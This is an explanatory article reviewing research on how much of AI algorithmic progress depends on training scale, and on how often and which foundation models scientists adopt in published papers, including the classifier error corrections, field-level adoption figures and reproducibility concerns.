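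Whitfill found some evidence that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is too high. Controlled experiments suggest a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent that determines how quickly loss falls as training data grows, whereas Ho and colleagues' value was about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so it could be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

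The factor of nine applies to the yearly growth rate, not to the final total. Applying it to the whole estimate would reduce the 22,000-fold gain over nine years to only about threefold. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments, where the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM even at a very small scale, so the full correction is probably too large. Still, if the 22,000-fold estimate may be far off, the extrapolation gains little support from coming close to it. Whitfill recommends experiments that vary algorithms and compute independently, which the FutureTech team did at small scale.

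### Data, mixture-of-experts and newer methods

Several critics think better data explains much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge makes this case in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Ho largely agrees. Ho noted in the Epoch AI newsletter that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

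The best experimental evidence comes from Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, which found a twelvefold gain from newer datasets at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Multiplying the FutureTech total by 12 would raise it to about 40,000 and cut the share of the two scale-dependent changes from 88% to about 68%. This calculation is rough because Patel and Han measured scores on benchmark questions, while Ho and colleagues used loss on a fixed set of texts. As Byrnes notes, better training data probably improves that loss much less.

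Patel and Han also caution against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. They think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable, which a small experiment at fixed compute cannot measure.

Corrections for mixture-of-experts models would instead raise the share that comes from scale-dependent changes. If the gain from these models grows with scale and reaches 7 at 10²² FLOPs, as in one of the studies that Forethought cites, the total would be almost 12,000 and the scale-dependent share about 97%. Byrnes suggests a smaller adjustment, from 2 to perhaps 3, after a commenter pointed to refinements in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Mixture-of-experts models also seem to need more training text per active parameter than dense models, so testing both at the same ratio may understate the gain.

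The same commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the FutureTech experiments had not covered, including new optimizers and ways to save memory on long texts. One of the paper's authors replied that the team knew of these methods and considered them important, but that the study covered only 2012 to the first half of 2023.

The study leaves out much of what has driven recent progress, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and most of the reinforcement learning that trains them by rewarding correct answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost more to run. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scales, because a model has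 to succeed sometimes before training can reward it. Nobody has yet measured how the gain from reinforcement learning depends on compute.

### Large and small developers

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large compute budgets much more than those with small ones. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, better algorithms may have made training only about 20 times more efficient. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would give about a 32-fold gain over ten years. For the largest developers, they describe gains of tens of thousands of times, well above the paper's current overall estimate of 3,360 times for 2023.

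The comparison with hardware is closer than the figure of 20 suggests. That figure seems to be calculated with 10¹⁶ FLOPs as the LSTM's budget. If 10¹⁶ FLOPs is the Transformer's budget, as in the worked example above, the gain is 14 × 2.6, or about 36, which is slightly more than the gain from hardware.

Small developers also benefit from changes that the total leaves out. Byrnes looked at nanochat, an open project that trains a model about as good as GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of almost 600 in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. If the hardware figure is about right, everything else together made training about 100 times cheaper, so software contributed far more than hardware to the drop in cost for this small model.

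Ho's comparison in the Epoch AI newsletter shows a similar pattern in a larger model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which suggests that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Growth in compute cannot explain this improvement, so the conclusion about large developers is fairly convincing for the change from LSTMs to Transformers but much weaker for AI development as a whole.

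### Limits on compute

If the largest gains appear only at large scale, anything that stops compute from growing could also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues mention energy shortages, chip supply and regulation as possible constraints. They add that limits on compute could make new methods harder to discover, because a method that greatly improves a large model may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small one.

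Forethought applies this to two policy proposals. One is an international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOPs to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its designers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so they also want to restrict research on algorithms. If much of that fall depends on ever-larger training runs, a cap alone would work better and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

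The other proposal, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOPs by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this to be hard because scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as compute grows. For example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

The effect of a compute cap is easy to exaggerate, though. Using the first version's figures, Forethought calculated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with growing compute, doubling about every 7 months, and 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so by this calculation later progress at fixed compute was much slower. But the calculation excludes the large gains from data that Patel and Han found at fixed compute, which a cap would not prevent.

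Those gains may also run out. Most of the datasets in *pretraining progress is mostly data* are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can only filter a fixed archive so far. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI models can extend the supply.

### Automated AI research

The same question affects predictions of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates without more chips. Models of this process usually depend on the returns to research. If doubling all the research ever done doubles software efficiency, the returns equal 1. Progress speeds up if returns are above 1 and fades if they are below 1.

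Published estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of 1. Ho argues in the Epoch AI newsletter that one correction would raise them and another would lower them. The estimates assume that software efficiency triples each year, but Ho's best guess is now about ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and faster progress implies higher returns. They also attribute some gains to research that may have come from larger training runs, which implies lower returns. On balance, Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before, but still gives about a 15% chance to software progress of five orders of magnitude in one year.

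Forethought thinks scale dependence could point to either slow or fast progress by automated researchers. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people believed, which suggests automated researchers would also progress slowly without more chips. But each increase in compute may make new kinds of algorithms worth using, and automated researchers working at 10³² FLOPs might find many that are useless today. It is hard to choose between these possibilities from the historical record, which contains only two large, scale-dependent changes, one of which corrected a mistake.

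Better training data could also weaken the compute bottleneck. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past dataset improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by training small models on different selections of text and comparing the results.

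## How scientists use foundation models

Trišović's other main AI project measures what models scientists use, which matters if large developers gain the most from better algorithms. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated that researchers adopted a foundation model in 1.5% of scientific papers published in 2024, up from 0.06% in 2016. Adopting a model meant either running it as it was or training it further. By 2024, the models that scientists adopted were also much smaller than those that developers were building.

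Trišović and Neil Thompson conceived the study and raised the money for it. Trišović also collected the first dataset and wrote the drafts. She shares first authorship with Alex Fogelson, who built the data pipeline and ran the formal analysis. Janakan Sivaloganathan, the remaining author, helped collect the data. They released the paper in November 2025 and revised it heavily in October 2026. The figures below come from the revision unless otherwise noted.

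### From a list of models to a count of papers

The team started with Epoch AI's list of 1,942 notable machine-learning models. They removed entries that were only designs or theories, such as the original Transformer, and kept 1,629 models, including AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. This definition of a foundation model is broader than most readers will expect, so the study covers the use of AI in science from well before chatbots.

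They then looked for papers citing these models in Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million papers. They obtained the text of 522,248 papers, with 1.43 million citations to the models. Most of the text came from Semantic Scholar's collection, and the team converted other papers from PDF files. They had built the converter because 62% of the open-access papers seemed to lack reference data, but later found that a bug in Semantic Scholar's interface had dropped results from large requests.

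A paper can cite a foundation model without using it. A paper on tumour scans might mention an image classifier in its introduction, run it unchanged on the scans, or train it further on them. To separate these cases, the team gave GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, a three-sentence passage containing each citation. They asked it to pretend to be the paper's author and classify the citation as background, use without changing the weights, or customization. A paper counts as a customizer if it has at least one customizing citation, and as a user if it has no customizing citations but at least one using citation.

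### Why small error rates matter

The classifier makes mistakes. *LLMs in Citation Intent Classification* (Fogelson, Trišović and Thompson, 2025) compares several methods on about 300 hand-labelled examples. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.67, and the open-weight Llama 3.1 scored 0.50. The models' answers often differed, and all of the models tended to count too many sentences as evidence of use.

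Customization is rare, so even a low error rate can distort its measured share. In 2024, about 0.3% of papers customized a model, 1.1% used one unchanged and 2.5% cited one only as background. Suppose the classifier wrongly counted 5% of the papers in the last two groups as customizers. Those groups make up 3.6% of all papers, so the error would raise the measured share from 0.3% to 0.48%, which is 60% too high. If the classifier missed 5% of the real customizers, the result would barely change, because the true share would be about 0.32% instead of 0.3%.

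Long papers make the problem worse, since one wrong label is enough to misclassify a paper. In the hand-labelled checks, GPT-4.1-mini mislabelled 2.8% of background sentences as use and 1.8% as customization. If its errors are independent, a paper with ten background citations has a 38% chance of at least one such error (1 − 0.954¹⁰). The classifier is less likely to miss a paper that does adopt a model, because it would have to miss every sentence that shows adoption. Adopting papers average about ten citing sentences, of which 2.9 show adoption.

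Trišović and colleagues therefore estimated how many papers the classifier had wrongly counted and subtracted them. They hand-checked papers with exactly one positive label, where reading a single sentence settles the question. For papers with a given number of citing sentences, the estimate is:

false-positive share = (share with exactly one positive label × share of those labels that are wrong) ÷ (chance that a wrongly counted paper has exactly one wrong label)

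In an invented example, 20% of papers with five citing sentences have exactly one positive label, and 30% of those labels are wrong, so 6% of the papers are wrongly counted because of a single label. Wrongly counted papers of this length have exactly one wrong label about 91% of the time, so the total share of papers wrongly counted is 6% ÷ 0.91, or 6.6%.

The team chose error rates at the high end for this calculation, so the corrected counts should, if anything, be too low. But they checked only 20 sentences for each type of paper, and a 30% error rate in a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 50%. In a few small groups of papers, the expected number of false positives was larger than the number of adopting papers counted, so the earliest shares, such as the 0.06% for 2016, are probably the least reliable.

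The team also corrected for papers behind paywalls. If 300 papers cited a model in some year and the team could read 100 of them, each of the 100 counts three times. This assumes that researchers use models in the same way in closed-access papers as in open ones. The team left 11 fields, including law, education and sociology, out of the main results because each readable paper would have had to count 15 or more times.

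### What scientists adopted

Scientists' adoption of foundation models grew by an average of about 50% a year from 2016 to 2024. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) emphasizes that this growth is more than a decade old. The group says it is "cautiously ambivalent" about predictions from the heads of AI companies that AI will soon transform science, though it thinks the predictions have the direction right.

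The overall share hides large differences between fields. The sizes, models and customization rates in this table cover papers published since 2023.

| Field | Papers adopting a model in 2024 | Average parameters of adopted models | Most-used model (share of adoption) | Adopters that customize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | 38% | 1 billion | BERT-Large (19%) | 47% |
| Computer science | 19% | 305 million | ResNet-152 (9%) | 40% |
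| Engineering | 4.3% | 98 million | ResNet-152 (14%) | 39% |
| Biology | 1.7% | 135 million | AlphaFold 2 (48%) | 19% |
| Psychology | 1.1% | 882 million | BERT-Large (15%) | 35% |
| Medicine | 1.0% | 120 million | ResNet-152 (13%) | 44% |
| Chemistry | 0.9% | 142 million | AlphaFold 2 (59%) | 11% |
| Economics | 0.9% | 695 million | Llama 3 70B (14%) | 28% |
| Physics | 0.5% | 103 million | ResNet-152 (15%) | 46% |

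ResNet-152 is an image classifier from 2015, BERT is a language model from 2018, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Chemists and biologists mostly use AlphaFold 2 as it is, which explains why so few of them customize their models. In medicine and physics, where general image classifiers are more common, nearly half of adopters train the model further on their own data.

Vision models account for 62% of all use, and the adopted models are typically three to six years old. According to the abstract, the share of language models is growing. However, an appendix table shows that language models grew 41% a year from 2021 to 2024, compared with 51% for vision models, so it is unclear whether language models were catching up. Models for biology grew much faster, at 152% a year.

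Open-weight models make up 78% of adoption, although closed models are growing faster. The other 22% includes both closed models and models whose status the team could not determine.

Trišović and colleagues see room for much more adoption of foundation models. They note that 36% of biomedical studies use microscopy and 8–11% of computational science papers rely on supercomputers. Those percentages are for fields where the tools are especially useful, whereas the 1.5% covers all of science. Adoption in linguistics and computer science already exceeds the supercomputing figure.

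### The size gap before and after the revision

In 2015, the mean model that scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the mean model that developers built. By 2024 this had reversed, and the mean model built was 6.9 times larger than the mean model adopted. Scientists moved to larger models over this period, but developers' models grew much faster.

The first version of the paper, titled *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*, used about half as many papers, put the open-weight share at 92%, and reported a 26-fold gap between the *median* model built and the median model adopted. The team changed both the sample and the type of average, so the fall from 26 to 6.9 does not mean scientists had caught up.

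The new averages may not be ordinary means either. In computer science, adopted models since 2023 average 305 million parameters, yet a quarter of them have at least 5 billion, so an ordinary mean would be at least 1.25 billion. The field averages are probably geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very large models. If the 6.9 is also a geometric mean, a few very large models cannot explain it.

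The main qualitative findings stayed the same after the revision. Adoption is growing quickly, with linguistics and computer science in the lead. Scientists use vision models the most, most of the models they adopt are open, and they use smaller models than developers are building. The size of that gap is much less certain. The open share is also less certain, because the share of adoption outside open-weight models rose from 8% to 22% between versions.

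A gap in parameters also may not mean that science is "falling behind". ResNet-152 has fewer than half as many parameters as VGG16, an older image classifier, and is more accurate. AlphaFold 2 has fewer than 100 million parameters, but it gives chemists a strong tool for predicting protein structures. Better training methods and data also let a newer model outperform an older one of the same size. Developers often keep the sizes of closed models secret, and Epoch AI's list includes models that nobody outside the companies that developed them could use.

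The age of the models is better evidence of a lag, because a scientist using a five-year-old language model is probably missing real improvements. But an old model can be good enough, and a scientist who needs to sort a million images into two categories may have no reason to pay for a larger one.

### Larger models and higher-impact papers

Trišović and colleagues argue that small models may be holding scientists back. Among papers that adopted a model, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a journal impact factor about 0.9 points higher and 1.2 times as many citations. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year.

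Model size explains little of the variation in either outcome, and the study's design cannot separate cause from correlation. A well-funded laboratory can afford more computing power and may publish in better-known journals anyway. Researchers who know the newest models may also choose more fashionable topics. The team reasonably calls the evidence "suggestive".

The effect would be modest even if it were entirely causal. By these figures, moving from the mean adopted model to one 6.9 times larger would add roughly 17% more citations and 0.75 points of impact factor. Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to whether a finding is correct or useful. Microsoft helped fund the study and OpenAI supplied research credits. Both companies sell access to large models. The team declared no competing interests.

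### Other measures of AI in science

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, trained BERT further to recognize AI-assisted research from titles and abstracts, then applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. It reached an F1 score of 0.875 against experts' labels, though recognizing AI-assisted research is easier than judging exactly how a paper used one particular model. Their use of BERT, which was already six years old, is itself an example of what Trišović's team calls customization.

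Hao and colleagues identified 310,957 AI-assisted papers, or 0.75% of the total. This is about half of Trišović's figure, but the two percentages neither confirm nor contradict each other because the studies differ in scope. Hao and colleagues covered papers from 1980 to 2025, most of which appeared when AI was rare. They also defined AI more broadly, including older statistical techniques such as principal component analysis, but left out computer science, where adoption is especially high.

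Both studies found that AI use is associated with more citations. In Hao and colleagues' data, AI papers received 98.7% more citations a year than other papers, and scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers. The advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which weakens selection as an explanation but does not rule it out.

They also found a drawback that Trišović's study could not detect. AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, and follow-on engagement between scientists was 22% lower. AI research clustered in areas with plenty of data. If that pattern holds, more adoption could help individual scientists while leaving some questions neglected, so not every paper without a foundation model is a missed opportunity.

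Surveys and usage logs suggest that far more than 1.5% of scientists use AI. Trišović also co-authored *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. It combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of specialized models and a survey of scientists. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed reported using some form of AI every day, and on average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week. The survey had 637 respondents in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026).

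These results are compatible with a low adoption rate in papers because much everyday use never leads to a citation. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Few researchers cite a chatbot that summarized an article or tidied a paragraph. Trišović's method also misses a model that a paper cites once as background and then uses without citing it again.

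The citation study is therefore best read as a measure of AI's use as a research instrument, such as a model that classifies scans or predicts proteins. Codreanu and colleagues similarly found that scientists used general language models for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialized models for predictions, data and classification in their own fields.

Timing accounts for some of the difference too. Trišović's data end in 2024, and papers published that year often report work done a year or more earlier. The Google and OpenAI studies are much more recent, but both companies sell the products they studied, the time savings are scientists' own estimates, and OpenAI sampled only people who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

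Using AI more also does not mean making proportionally more discoveries. Nearly half of the surveyed researchers told the Google team that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, and many wanted help checking AI output. Hall (2026) reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has so far been less help with laboratory work. A model can propose a hundred candidate molecules in an afternoon, but researchers still have to test them.

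### Unequal access and open models

Trišović's interest in adoption comes partly from a concern about who controls AI. *The AI Revolution in Science*, her talk at a 2024 symposium on open source, presented an early version of the study with almost 100,000 papers. Its subtitle referred to "De-democratization, and the Vital Role of Open Source". De-democratization here means that AI research becomes concentrated in the few organizations that can afford the necessary computing power. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed used the word in a 2020 paper on the compute gap between companies and universities.

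Trišović argued in the abstract for a 2025 seminar in Barcelona, *The AI frontier*, that industry's control over talent and resources could affect the independence of academic research. She reported that researchers working on socially significant issues preferred open-source models, and concluded that open AI is important for scientific and social goals.

The adoption study partly supports these concerns, because it shows that scientists rely heavily on open-weight models and would lose a great deal if developers stopped releasing them. But it does not show why scientists choose small models. They may lack the hardware for larger ones, or the small ones may be sufficient. Closed models also complicate the argument, because a scientist without a graphics processor can use a very large model for a modest fee. The scientist gets more capability but cannot inspect the model, change its weights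 freely or keep a copy.

Keeping a copy of a model is essential for reproducibility, the subject of Trišović's earlier work on research code. A developer can update or withdraw a closed model without notice, and then the same script may give different answers. Trišović's own project has this problem because its central step depends on GPT-4.1-mini. Fogelson and colleagues called their reliance on closed models "concerning" and said that silent updates and missing version records threaten attempts to repeat such work. Trišović told MIT News that she wants to study AI's effects on the scientific method as well as access to it.

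An open model might have been good enough with more training. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) tested open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on a similar task and found that further training on a small amount of labelled data significantly improved them. Fogelson and colleagues also recommended training open models on larger citation datasets. An open classifier would let other researchers repeat the sorting step years later with the same weights.

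Outsiders cannot repeat the full analysis with any model because Trišović and colleagues have not yet released the dataset and executable notebooks. They have published their prompt, error rates and weighting formulas, and have promised to release the rest of these materials when a journal or conference publishes the paper.
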